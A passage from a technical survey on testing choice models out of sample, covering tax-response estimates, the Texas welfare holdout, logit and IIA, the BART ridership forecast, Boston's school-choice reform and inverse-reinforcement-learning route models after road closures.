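| Men in couples | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The average prediction is very close, partly because the error for single men offsets those for women. For single men, a forecast of no response would have been more accurate than the model's. The gap between prediction and outcome is 0.039 for single men, which is more than six standard errors, and the gap for women in couples is more than five standard errors, so the model fails the interval criterion for both groups.

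Thoresen and Vattø judge the gaps by their consequences and call even the largest one minuscule. An elasticity of 0.026 means that a worker in the top bracket adds about ten minutes to a 39-hour week in response to the reform. They calculate that if a ministry used 0.06 when the true value was 0.02, a 1% change in the share that workers keep would throw its revenue forecast off by less than 100 million kroner, out of about 280 billion in personal income tax. That standard is fair for a ministry's purposes, but the Norwegian model passed a test in which the true response was close to zero, and the Quebec model passed one in which the estimate was too noisy to contradict it.

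The benchmark estimate was also uncertain, in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Workers with high incomes got the largest tax cuts, and their hours and pay develop differently from those of other workers. A man who happened to work a lot of overtime in one year will probably work less three years later, whatever happens to taxes, so if his taxes were cut, the cut will appear to have reduced his hours. In a randomized trial, the starting hours of the two groups would differ only by chance, but here the estimate depends on how the analyst corrects for such effects. With no controls, Thoresen and Vattø got an elasticity of hours of 0.021. Adding personal characteristics brought it to −0.002, and their two ways of controlling for starting hours raised it to 0.048 and 0.038. For earned income, the same steps moved the elasticity from −0.188 to 0.055.

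People may also need time to respond. Thoresen and Vattø cite work by Zhiyang Jia and Vattø in which women in couples make only a third of their full adjustment in the first year after a policy change and take about seven years to nearly complete it. Measuring over four years instead of three did raise the estimated response of hours worked.

Britain's Working Families' Tax Credit, which topped up the earnings of low-paid parents, let researchers check simulations from preference models against comparisons of eligible and ineligible single women. Thoresen and Vattø report that the results of those comparisons differed considerably between studies, because other family taxes and benefits changed in the same years and researchers chose different periods. In Australia, a simulated effect on lone parents differed from the measured one in the short term, and the researchers suggested slow adjustment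 as the cause. That may well be right, but slow adjustment could be used to explain away almost any forecast that was too large.

A model can also go out of date without a reform. *Explaining the declining labor supply responsiveness of married women* (2024), a presentation from Statistics Norway, deals with a decline over time in married women's labor supply response, as estimated by such a model. If their tastes changed, preference weights from an earlier decade will overstate how they react to a tax cut today. If only their wages, children or partners' incomes changed, the old weights could still be right, as long as the analyst updates those inputs.

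### Holding out Texas

Large reforms are rare, so an analyst may not have one to test against. Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, used differences between American states instead. States set their own welfare benefits, so women in different states live under different policies at the same time. Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of welfare participation to women in some states and held out Texas, where benefits lay outside the range of the others, to test whether the model could predict behavior under benefits unlike those it was fitted to.

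To forecast welfare use in Texas, a behavioral or statistical model must extrapolate to a benefit well below those in the fitted states. In an example with invented figures, monthly benefits range from 500 to 700 dollars in the fitted states, and Texas pays 200. The share of women on welfare is 16% where the benefit is 500 dollars and 24% where it is 700. A statistical model that draws a straight line through these points forecasts 4% for Texas and −4% for a state that pays nothing. A more flexible curve would avoid the negative forecast, but the analyst has no data to determine its shape below 500 dollars. Giving each state its own constant improves the fit, but it makes the forecast harder because the analyst has no constant for Texas.

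In a behavioral model, a woman compares the benefit with what she could earn. A Texan who could earn 700 dollars a month gives up 500 by going on welfare. A woman in another state who could earn 1,100 and would get a benefit of 600 also gives up 500, and her choices are in the data. The model can therefore use differences in wages to predict choices in Texas, as Todd and Wolpin's model did for the Mexican subsidy. This requires either assuming that 500 dollars matters as much to the poorer woman as to the richer one or using a formula for how much more it matters.

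Keane and Wolpin report that this kind of holdout can help both to validate a model and to choose between models. One advantage is that the held-out women live in the same years as the others, so a national recession affects both groups. But Texans may differ from other Americans in tastes, and the state's low benefits may reflect a local dislike of welfare that also keeps women from claiming. If a model predicts too much welfare use in Texas, an analyst can't tell whether the model gets the response to benefit levels wrong or Texans are more reluctant to claim.

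## Predicting choices when options are added or removed

Women in Texas faced lower welfare benefits than women in other states, but they chose among the same options. Other changes add an option, such as a new rail line, or remove one, as when a school closes.

### How logit divides the shares

For any two options i and k, the logit formula gives

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(k)} = \frac{e^{V_i}/\sum_j e^{V_j}}{e^{V_k}/\sum_j e^{V_j}} = e^{V_i - V_k}.$$

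The sums cancel, so the ratio of two options' shares doesn't depend on any other option. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Since the ratios between old options can't change, a new option that attracts 10% of people must take a tenth of each old option's share. When an option disappears, its users must spread over the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares.

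Logit can mispredict choices when a new option closely resembles an existing one. In a standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. All three options have the same measured value, so logit predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, and driving falls from 50% to 33%. But a bus's color gives drivers no reason to switch, so plausibly 50% still drive and 25% take each bus.

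Removing an option causes the reverse error. If a town with the plausible split of 50% car, 25% red bus and 25% blue bus loses its blue bus, logit predicts that two-thirds of the blue-bus riders will switch to driving, raising the car share to 67%, but nearly all of them would take the red bus.

The mistake comes from how logit treats the random parts of utility. A commuter whose car is at the garage has a reason to take a bus of either color. Logit instead draws an independent random part for each bus, which gives buses a second chance of being the best option that morning.

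### Letting similar options compete

A nested logit model puts similar options into a group, or nest. The commuter chooses between the car and the bus, and then between the two buses. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how independent the random parts of the two buses are. The share that takes a bus is

$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{e^{\lambda I}}{e^{V_{\text{car}}} + e^{\lambda I}}, \qquad I = \log\!\left(e^{V_{\text{red}}/\lambda} + e^{V_{\text{blue}}/\lambda}\right).$$

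The term λI is the value of having both buses to choose from. If all three measured values are 0, the share of people who drive is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This share is 33% when λ = 1, where the model is ordinary logit, and 41% when λ = 0.5. It approaches 50% as λ approaches 0.

An analyst who has seen only cars and red buses can't estimate λ. With one bus in the nest, λI equals the red bus's value whatever λ is, so every λ fits the old data equally well. She has to assume a value for λ or estimate it from other options that resemble each other.

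A random coefficients model, also called mixed logit, lets the weights differ from person to person. Suppose the bus is worth 3 more than the car to half the commuters and 3 less to the other half. Before the blue bus arrives, 95% of the bus lovers and 5% of the car lovers ride the bus, or 50% overall. Afterward, 98% of the bus lovers and 9% of the car lovers ride a bus, so 47% of all commuters still drive and each bus carries 27%. IIA holds within each group but not for the town as a whole, because most blue-bus riders are bus lovers, who mostly rode the red bus already. Including measured differences between commuters has the same effect. For example, a logit model that includes each commuter's distance from the bus stop predicts that most blue-bus riders will be people who live near the stop.

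Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden devised a test of IIA in 1984. If IIA holds, an analyst can drop one option, along with everyone who chose it, and the weights she estimates from the remaining people should be about the same. The test statistic is

$$(\hat\beta_r - \hat\beta_f)'\,\big[\hat\Sigma_r - \hat\Sigma_f\big]^{-1}(\hat\beta_r - \hat\beta_f),$$

where β is the list of estimated weights, Σ describes their uncertainty, and the subscripts mark the reduced and the full set of options. If IIA holds, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights. Suppose the weight on minutes is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.010 in the full data, and −0.13 with a standard error of 0.015 without the bus riders. The statistic is 0.03² / (0.015² − 0.010²) = 7.2, above the 5% cutoff of 3.8, so the analyst rejects IIA.

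The test covers only existing options. They can pass because none of them resemble each other, even though a new option may closely resemble one of them. A rejection can also come from another flaw, such as a missing variable, and doesn't show which nests to build.

### The BART forecast

The best-known forecast for an option that nobody had used is the one for San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). McFadden describes the project in ACCESS, a transportation research magazine. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Such models are hard to use for forecasting the effect of a new rail line. McFadden proposed modeling individual travelers instead. His team surveyed Bay Area residents in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the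 same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that his team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. These two figures cover only trips to work, although Henderson, in a short biography of McFadden, applies them to Bay Area travelers in general.

Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), a conference paper from the same university, gives the details. Train fitted a logit model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. He then added BART reached on foot, by bus and by car as three new options. He could calculate the times and costs of a BART trip, but the model also has a constant for each option, which represents everything unmeasured about it. The constants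 for BART could not be estimated from the old data, so Train assumed that driving to BART was like driving to a bus, and that walking or taking a bus to BART was like walking to a bus.

The table compares the forecasts with the choices of about 635 workers surveyed after BART opened. The last two columns leave out the option of walking to BART.

| Way of getting to work | Actual | Forecast | Actual, no walking to BART | Forecast, no walking to BART |
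|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 59.5% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 55.8% |
| Shared car | 21.6% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 10.7% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Bus, reached by car | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 0.6% | 7.5% | | |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| BART, reached by car | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| **All BART** | **6.8%** | **12.3%** | **6.2%** | **6.3%** |

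With every option included, the model forecast nearly twice as many BART riders as there were. This was closer than the official forecast of 15%, but the sampling error in the actual share of 6.8% is only about 2 points either way, too small to explain the gap. Almost all of the error is in the number of riders who walk to the station. The model forecast that 7.5% of workers would do this, about 48 people in a sample of this size, but only four did.

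The famous pair of figures appears only in the last two columns, for which Train dropped the four people who had walked to BART from the sample and removed that option for everyone else. The BART shares then add up to 6.3% and 6.2%, the same as McFadden's figures, so his very probably come from this calculation. If they do, the 6.3% isn't a pure forecast, because nobody could have known before the trains ran that walking to BART was the option to leave out. The near-exact match is also partly luck. With 39 BART riders out of 631 workers, the 95% interval is about 4.3% to 8.1%, and any forecast in that range would have been consistent with the data.

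McFadden wrote that his team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons." They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so they underrated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would keep using buses.

### Why the model overestimated walking to BART

The model forecast that 25.9% of workers would use some form of transit, but only 18.9% did, so it overpredicted transit use by 37%. Train considered three explanations, of which IIA was the most obvious. BART resembles a bus in many ways, and a logit model that treats the five ways of using transit as unrelated will overpredict how many people switch from cars to transit. Train built two alternatives that work like a nested logit, with a choice among driving alone, sharing a car and transit, followed by a choice among transit options. One values transit by its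 most likely option alone, and the other by all the options together. They overpredicted transit use by 35% and 22%, respectively. Train concluded that IIA was not a primary cause, though it might contribute. But the second alternative removed about two-fifths of the excess, so the contribution may not be small.

The second possibility was that walking to BART had some drawback that no earlier option had. Train fitted the same model to the workers surveyed after the opening, and the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus. If all workers were alike, lowering the forecast from 7.5% to 0.6% would take a penalty of about 2.5 in the model's units, which under its weights equals 37 more minutes of walking a day. The same problem arose with the imaginary tunnel in the commuter's example.

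Train also tested whether people felt differently about a minute of walking, waiting or riding when it involved BART instead of a bus. Walks to BART might be less pleasant, for example, because parking lots surround many of the stations. He found no significant differences, but only four people in the sample walked to BART, so the test for walking could have missed a large difference. It is therefore still possible that, as McFadden suggested, people were less willing to walk than the model assumed.

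The third explanation is that the walking times used as inputs were inaccurate. They came from a computer simulation of the transit network. For 1975, analysts took a version planned for 1980, which included many new bus lines, and deleted the lines that didn't exist yet. They left the walking times unchanged, though fewer lines mean longer walks. The average walk to the bus in the data from before BART was 1.78 times the average afterward, although the bus system had hardly changed. The model did forecast too many bus riders, and later walking times that were too short would cause that error even if the model's weights were perfect. Walking times to BART were probably more accurate, because planners knew where the stations would be.

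Removing the walking option also shows that, when workers differ, IIA can hold for each worker without holding for the whole sample. The removal freed 7.5 points of forecast share. If IIA held for the whole sample, driving alone would have received 58% of those points, matching its share of the remaining forecast, but it received 35%. Driving to BART received 18%, although it had only 4% of the remaining forecast. This happened because the model redistributes each worker's probabilities separately, and workers with a high forecast probability of walking to BART tend to live where other ways of using BART are also convenient.

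In *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, McCarthy (1982) fitted logit models to another set of before-and-after data on BART commuters. He found that the form and weights of the earlier model carried over to the later period, though he called the wider evidence on such transfers inconclusive. This is compatible with Train's result, because a forecast can fail due to a new option's constant or a wrong walking time even when the weights on time and cost stay the same.

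### Ridership forecasts and their inputs

A transit agency usually wants to know the number of riders, which depends on how many trips people make as well as the share that goes by rail. BART's own first forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), and the actual number was 131,400. As far as the article's author knows, few later ridership forecasts for rail systems in other American cities came close, even though McFadden's models were available. The author therefore questions the methods and motives behind overly optimistic forecasts. McFadden likewise thought the official BART forecast was partly due to boosterism.

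Ridership totals are poor tests of a preference model because several errors can produce the same miss. Suppose a planner forecasts 1 million trips a day and a rail share of 10%, or 100,000 riders, and the line carries 50,000. If people made 800,000 trips and 6.25% of them were by rail, both forecasts were too high. The share may be wrong because the planner misjudged how people weigh time against money, or because the trains run less often than promised. To separate these errors, an analyst has to rerun the original model with the actual number of trips and the actual timetables. If the rerun is accurate, the estimated preferences were fine and the inputs were wrong.

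### Boston's school choice reform

Two economists carried out that procedure in Boston. From 1988 to 2013, the city had three school zones with 25 to 30 elementary schools each. Families ranked the schools in their zone, plus any others within a mile and a few citywide schools, and an algorithm assigned places. In the algorithm, each child applies to the family's top choice. A full school turns away the applicants with the lowest priority, even those it had provisionally accepted, and they apply to their next choice. No family can gain by misstating its preferences under this algorithm, so an analyst can treat the rankings as honest.

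The mayor wanted to send children to schools closer to home, partly to save money on buses. Attempts to redraw the zones in 2003 and 2009 had failed. The city commissioned Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to forecast the effects of the competing plans, and delayed its decision until the forecasts were ready. The plan it chose gave every address its own list of schools, which included every school within a mile, the nearest schools in each of the city's upper quality tiers, and a few others. For the average applicant to Kindergarten 1, the year before compulsory schooling, the reform removed sixteen options, added three and kept nine.

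Pathak and Shi recorded their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* in January 2014, before they had any data on choices under the new lists. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (2018) compares those forecasts with the outcome. In it, they argue that recording forecasts in advance guards against data mining better than a holdout does, because even hearsay about a result can influence a modeler. They know of no other study since BART that published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them.

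They compared three models:

- A logit model gives each school a constant and puts weights on walking distance, having a sibling at the school, already attending it, test scores and similar features.
- A mixed logit model lets the weights on distance, test scores, school demographics and two other features vary between families.
- A simple rule requires no estimation. Children stay in their current school if they can, or join a sibling. Otherwise families prefer the higher quality tier and, within a tier, the closer school.

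The rule resembles one the city had used in its own analysis. Pathak and Shi couldn't finish estimating the mixed logit in time, so they recorded its exact form beforehand and its forecasts later.

In some ways this was an easier test than BART. The schools added to a family's list were new to that family, but other families had ranked them for years, so a constant for each school could be estimated from existing data. Families also submitted whole rankings, which logit treats as a series of choices, each made from the schools not yet ranked. A list of three schools therefore shows which school the family would choose if its favorite closed, and which it would choose if the second closed too. Many of the removed schools had never attracted the families who lost them. The reform took away 63% of the average applicant's options, but only 32% of the schools that families had ranked in their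 top five.

Pathak and Shi first tested the method by using 2012 data to forecast 2013, a year without a reform. The two logit models were almost equally accurate and usually better than the simple rule. When they predicted which of two schools a family preferred, the logit models were wrong 18% of the time and the rule 30%. But even without a reform, the forecasts were too confident. For neighborhood outcomes such as the distance children would travel, the logit models' 95% intervals contained the actual figure only about 70% of the time.

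### The applicants nobody expected

For the reform itself, Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes in each of 14 neighborhoods: a child's chance of getting into a top-tier school, the distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place. For Kindergarten 1, the logit models beat the simple rule, as in the rehearsal. For Kindergarten 2, when compulsory schooling begins, the rule did slightly better on two of the three outcomes.

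They then reran the forecasts with the children who had actually applied in 2014, keeping the preference weights from before the reform. This time the logit models did better than the simple rule in both grades on nearly every measure, and about equally well on the number of children without a place. The simple rule had done well earlier for Kindergarten 2 because its error in predicting families' choices offset an error in the forecast of who would apply. Train's headline figures are somewhat similar, since the forecast BART total matched but the forecast share for driving alone was 4 points too low and the combined share for the two bus options was nearly 3 points too high.

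Refitting the logit models to the choices that families made after the reform hardly improved the forecasts. Pathak and Shi conclude that the preferences they had estimated were stable. The new website showed each school's quality tier, which might have changed what families looked for, but the effect was small. The simple rule forecast that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first, and fewer than 35% did. The comparison is good evidence that the weights did not shift, but weaker evidence that the model is right, because the refitted models use the same formula as the old ones and would share any fault in it.

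The applicant forecast was wrong for three reasons. More children than expected moved up from Kindergarten 1, because Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the school system recorded their places. Fewer new children applied than earlier trends suggested. A separate office had also introduced a new language test that made fewer children eligible for English-learner programs.

The shortfall of new applicants is hard to classify. If Boston had fewer five-year-olds that year, the forecast had an error in an input, like the walking times for BART. If parents turned to charter or private schools, the preference model had left out a choice they made. Pathak and Shi had no data on children outside the public system, so they couldn't tell which had happened. They modeled choices only among public schools, partly because many families listed few schools because they were confident of getting in, so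 a short list didn't mean that the family preferred a private school. Rerunning a forecast with the actual applicants therefore doesn't test whether the model can predict who applies, even if the reform itself influenced that.

The mixed logit performed almost exactly like the plain logit, but this doesn't show that IIA is harmless. Pathak and Shi suggest that the random coefficients had little left to explain because the data were so detailed, including each child's walking distance to every school. As with the workers who lived near BART, the measured differences already made nearby schools compete with each other more than with distant ones.

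Boston's officials needed to compare plans, which requires less accuracy than forecasting each outcome. Pathak and Shi checked how often their forecasts would have ranked two plans in the wrong order. They had no data on plans that the city didn't adopt, so they used a logit model fitted to the actual applicants and choices of 2014 as the standard. With the old weights and the actual applicants, 5% of the comparisons changed order. With the forecast applicants, 16% did. The simple rule reversed nearly a third, and guessing would reverse half. Because the standard is itself a logit model, the 5% mainly measures how little the weights changed. The 16% is more troubling, and it varied by neighborhood. In Allston-Brighton, the type of plan that Boston adopted appeared to offer nearly the best access to good schools with the forecast applicants, but with the actual applicants it ranked ahead of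 only the old system.

In Boston, schools don't set prices, so an analyst could forecast the results of shorter school lists from families' choices and the assignment rules. Companies, however, can respond when a rival disappears. If two airlines merge, the forecast fare depends on how many of one airline's passengers would otherwise have flown with the other, and on how the merged airline sets fares in response. Pathak and Shi cite a 2006 study by Peters in which simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict fares afterward. They also cite Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008), who argue that simulated price effects of mergers differ markedly from estimates based on before-and-after comparisons. From an inaccurate fare forecast alone, an analyst can't tell whether the model misjudged the passengers or the airline.

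## Route-choice models on altered road networks

Route choice seems ideal for testing a preference model under changed conditions. A phone's GPS can record the choice a driver makes at each junction, and a map shows which turns were possible. If a bridge closes, the analyst can delete it from the map, and drivers have no obvious reason to change how they value time and tolls that same day.

Researchers can test a route-choice model on new trips over the same roads, on trips to destinations they left out of training, or on trips people make after a road closes, opens or gains a toll. Only the third test involves a change in the roads or prices that drivers face, and evidence from it is the scarcest.

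### Choosing a route one link at a time

A logit model can treat each complete route as an option, but a city has too many routes between two points to list, so analysts often use a short list. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) gave two of their comparison models only the five shortest routes for each trip, although drivers sometimes took others.

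Recursive logit, which Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013, does away with the list. Let v(s, a) be the measured value of taking link a from junction s, and let s′ be the junction where that link ends. The value V of being at a junction is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{\,v(s,a) + V(s')}, \qquad V(\text{destination}) = 0,$$

and a driver at s takes link a with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = e^{\,v(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)}.$$

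This is the soft Bellman recursion, which repeats the log-sum calculation from the commuter's fork at every junction. When the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a route, the values of the junctions in between cancel:

$$P(\text{route}) = e^{\,\sum v - V(\text{origin})}.$$

A driver who chooses link by link therefore picks among all possible routes by the ordinary logit formula, and the modeler doesn't have to list the routes. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, leads to the same formula. They applied it to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The two methods differ mainly in how they compute V. Recursive logit solves a system of linear equations, because the recursion is linear in $e^V$, while maximum-entropy IRL usually repeats the recursion until the values stop changing.

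The sum over routes includes routes with loops, so it can be infinite. Suppose a driver at some junction can circle either of two blocks, and each circuit has a value of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways of making n circuits, each with a weight of $e^{-cn}$, so the sum is finite only if $2e^{-c}$ is less than 1. If each minute of travel lowers a route's value by 0.1, each circuit must take more than about 6.9 minutes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) proves the general condition for a finite sum and reports that training became unstable when link values came close to zero. A new road adds loops, so a model that works on the old network may give no forecast on the new one.

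### Closing a bridge in the model

The commuter with the weights 0.1 and 0.2 can take the highway, as before, for 20 minutes and 3 dollars. She can also drive 10 minutes on a local road to a junction by the river, then take either a bridge for another 20 minutes or a riverside road for 22. The value of being at the junction is $\log(e^{-2.0}+e^{-2.2}) \approx -1.40$. Subtracting 1.0 for the 10-minute drive there gives −2.40 for the local road, compared with −2.6 for the highway.

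| Route | Minutes | Toll | Share, all roads open | Share, bridge closed | Share, riverside road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | $3 | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Local road and bridge | 30 | none | 30% | | 40% |
| Local road and riverside road | 32 | none | 25% | 35% | |

To model the bridge closure, the analyst deletes the bridge's link and solves the recursion again with the same weights. Because the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), it predicts that displaced drivers will split between the other two routes in proportion to those routes' old shares, which may put too many on the highway. Later versions, such as nested recursive logit, relax this assumption.

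Deleting a closed bridge from the modeled road network produces different forecasts from making it unattractive. If the analyst leaves the bridge in the network and adds a penalty equivalent to 30 minutes of travel time, the model still forecasts that 2% of commuters will drive over it.

### New trips on the same roads

Barnes and colleagues believe their Google Maps study is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They trained on about 110 million recorded trips over a road graph of about 200 million segments. Their reward combines features such as predicted travel time, distance and road type with a separate number for every segment. They tested the model on trips from different days in the same two weeks as the training trips. Its best route exactly matched the driver's 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used predicted travel times plus hand-tuned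 penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

Much of this gain comes from the link-specific numbers. For driving in nine metropolitan areas, a neural network using only shared features beat the baseline by 3.5 percentage points, and adding the link-specific numbers raised the gain to 7.6 points. Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although posts block it, and the model learned a large negative reward.

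These corrections help as long as the road network doesn't change. If the city of Spokane removed the posts, the model would still predict that drivers would avoid the spot, because its learned penalty treats a ban as a dislike. The model would also have no correction for a newly built road, just as Train could not estimate a constant for walking to BART in advance.

Barnes and colleagues also test each region's model in other regions, where it is less accurate. They read the drop as a sign of local preferences, but it could also come from differences in the maps, for example if the same road type covers wide avenues in one city and narrow streets in another.

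The trips come from people using the app's navigation, so many drivers were probably following a route the app suggested. Tran and colleagues point out that routes selected by a platform do not necessarily reveal what the population prefers. After a closure, records like these would partly reflect where the app sent people. Barnes and colleagues write that they applied the model in Google Maps, but they report accuracy only on recorded trips and no A/B test on live users.

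Accuracy on held-out trips also revealed little about how drivers plan. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a driver at a junction weighs all the routes onward, while Bayesian IRL assumes that she weighs only the best one. In the nine metropolitan areas, the versions with the richest reward matched 50.1% and 49.9% of driving routes, respectively. However, their forecasts can differ after a road closes. If the riverside road closes, the maximum-entropy model forecasts that the commuter's highway share will rise from 45% to 60%. Bayesian IRL forecasts no change, because the riverside road was never the best route onward from the junction. It forecasts no change under any weights that make the bridge better than the riverside road, so refitting the model to the old shares would not remove the disagreement.

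### Destinations left out of training

Zhao and Liang used six days of GPS records from Shanghai taxis in April 2015, on a part of the network with 712 road links. They dropped trips of fewer than 15 links, because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and every model predicted them about equally well, which left 24,470 trips. They compared standard route models with three neural networks. The first copies drivers' turns directly, and the second is a version of GAIL. The third, RCM-AIRL, learns a reward and a policy together by training them against a classifier that distinguishes real trips from generated ones.

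On ordinary held-out trips, RCM-AIRL did best. After training on 10,000 trips, its average edit distance was 0.228, meaning that about 23% of the links had to change to turn its route into a real one. When several real routes existed for the same origin and destination, Zhao and Liang compared the predicted route only with the closest one.

The next test used only destinations that had not appeared in training. RCM-AIRL again did best, and it beat the standard models even with only 100 training trips. With 100 or 1,000 trips, copying did much worse than the other methods, but with 10,000 it did about as well as RCM-AIRL. So with enough data, this test hardly distinguished a model that had learned a reward from one that had only learned which way drivers turn.

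The new destinations in this setting differ little from those in the training data. The links average 200 meters, and 664 of the 712 were the destination of some trip, so unless Zhao and Liang excluded whole districts, most of the excluded destinations lay a block or two from one in the training data. The model also receives features such as the distance along the shortest path and the number of turns on it, rather than the destination's identity, and these features look much the same for an unfamiliar address. Without them, the edit distance rose to 0.829, and many of the generated trips circled without arriving.

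Zhao and Liang also removed one link from the network and used every model to predict new routes between one origin and destination. In the original data, 59 trips between those two points had used 12 routes. They recalculated the features on the altered map and kept the trained models unchanged, as a changed-conditions test requires. They acknowledge that they had no trips from a real closure to compare with the predictions. They judge that RCM-AIRL behaves as one would intuitively expect, but this is weak evidence, since any model that avoids the missing link and reaches the destination by a short route would look sensible.

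The feature importances indicate that RCM-AIRL and recursive logit would probably make different predictions for some road closures. For RCM-AIRL, the most important feature was distance to the destination, while for recursive logit it was whether a link is a "living street," a residential street with low speed limits. Zhao and Liang suggest that living streets may be a stand-in for slow travel in recursive logit. Closing a main road whose shortest detour runs through living streets would show which model's predictions are closer to drivers' behavior.

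### Observed closures, tolls and new roads

Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 15, 2026. They conclude that the evidence is strongest for planning on large networks, rewards that depend on context, incomplete records and generating daily schedules, and limited for actual interventions and for transfer from one network to another. They tabulate 12 representative studies and credit none of them with forecasting behavior after an observed closure, toll or new road. The review does not claim to be exhaustive, so such a study may exist, but a careless search is unlikely to explain the gap because they were looking for intervention tests.

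The study in their table that comes closest to a transfer test is from 2024, by Song and colleagues, who inferred rewards for people's daily activities from mobile phone signals and tested whether the rewards carried over between settings. Tran and colleagues note that such signals show only roughly what people are doing, and that the study has limited evidence on real transport policies. Zhao and Liang list new networks and entirely new cities as topics for future research.

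Tran and colleagues propose testing claims about interventions with the same procedure as for the commuter's toll. They would judge the forecast by the probability it gave to the routes people took and by how well it matched the change in traffic on each road. If no real intervention is available, an analyst can change an artificial network and simulate drivers with known preferences, though this has the same limits as the earlier experiments with a simulated expert.

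They also suggest duplicating a link in the map to see whether the forecast changes. If a mapmaker redraws the bridge as two parallel links, one for each lane, recursive logit counts them as two routes and cuts the highway's forecast share from 45% to 35%, though the bridge itself has not changed. This is the same problem as in the red and blue bus example. An analyst can run this check without new data, and a model that fails it is likely to mispredict the effect of a new road that runs alongside an old one.

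Ordinary held-out tests also need care, because randomly splitting trips can put the same traveler, destination and nearby links in both the training and test data. Tran and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of travelers, destinations, periods or networks, depending on what the analyst wants to claim.

### Traffic after a closure

The forecasts for the closed bridge assume that travel times on the other roads stay the same. But the drivers who used the bridge now take those roads, which slows traffic for everyone on them, including people who never used the bridge.

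Suppose each additional percentage point of commuters adds 24 seconds to the highway trip and 6 seconds to the riverside trip. If the highway's share rose from 45% to 65%, the highway trip would take about 28 minutes, and fewer than 65% of commuters would choose it. The analyst has to find shares and travel times that are consistent with each other. Here the highway's share settles at 57%, with a trip of just under 25 minutes, while the riverside trip takes about 34. A forecast that left out congestion would put the highway's share at 65%, which is about 7 points too high, even with correct weights.

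Refitting the model would then make it worse. An analyst who still assumes that the highway takes 20 minutes and the riverside trip 32, and who keeps the weight on dollars fixed, can explain the 57% only by lowering the weight on minutes from 0.1 to about 0.074. That lowers the estimated value of time from 30 dollars an hour to about 22. She would wrongly report that the closure had changed drivers' preferences, because she had not accounted for the change in traffic.

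Congestion can thus make a good preference model forecast badly or mask the errors of a bad one. Tran and colleagues conclude that a model that holds traffic fixed can't support forecasts for tolls or closures, and that studies should recompute everyone's choices together with network conditions. To test the preferences alone, an analyst can instead put the travel times measured after the closure into the old model, much as Pathak and Shi reran their Boston forecasts with the children who actually applied.

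None of the Shanghai models could pass the full test, because their features include the length and class of each link but no travel times. The Google model does include travel times predicted from past traffic, but Barnes and colleagues note that these predictions are static. After a road closure, they would be wrong on the roads that drivers switch to.

### Habit and learning

Researchers can test a route-choice model twice when a bridge collapses and later reopens, as the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis did in 2007 and 2008. The model must predict which routes drivers take after the collapse and after the reopening. If preferences are fixed and travel times return to their old levels, the model predicts that each route's share of drivers will too. In the commuter's town, 30% of drivers would use the bridge again.

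Suppose, however, that only half the drivers reconsider their route when the bridge reopens, and the rest keep their current routes. Only 15% of drivers then use the bridge. An analyst might conclude that people dislike the new bridge, although half of them haven't reconsidered their route. Before the collapse, the same habit would have looked like a preference for the old bridge.

Recursive models have trouble with this because they assume that the driver's present situation contains everything relevant to her next choice. Tran and colleagues note that habitual plans and unobserved information, among other things, can violate this assumption. They suggest checking whether earlier trips help predict the next turn after the model accounts for the driver's location, destination and conditions. If they do, the model should probably include yesterday's route in its description of the situation,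 and the analyst can then forecast the return to a bridge separately from the first detour.

A similar error arises at the start of a closure, because drivers need time to learn the new network. Zhao and Liang recalculated the shortest distances on the altered map, which implicitly assumes that every driver knows the new network at once. A taxi driver may come close to knowing it, and someone with a navigation app may not need to. Other drivers try a few roads to find out how long each one takes, and they get notice of a planned closure but not of a collapse.

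The timing of the observations therefore affects what the analyst is testing. Traffic in the first week after the closure depends heavily on how fast drivers learn the alternatives. After several months, drivers should know them, but some will have changed jobs or moved house, and others may take the train or work from home. A route model that takes each trip and its destination as given can't predict those responses, even though the closure caused them.

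## Risk and strategy models moved to new laboratory tasks

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the prizes, the odds or the number of options and see within minutes how people respond, whereas researchers who study route choice have to wait for an event such as a bridge closure. Economists and psychologists have run laboratory experiments like these for decades, so they can fit a model to one experiment and check its predictions against the results of many others.

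### One gamble, two theories

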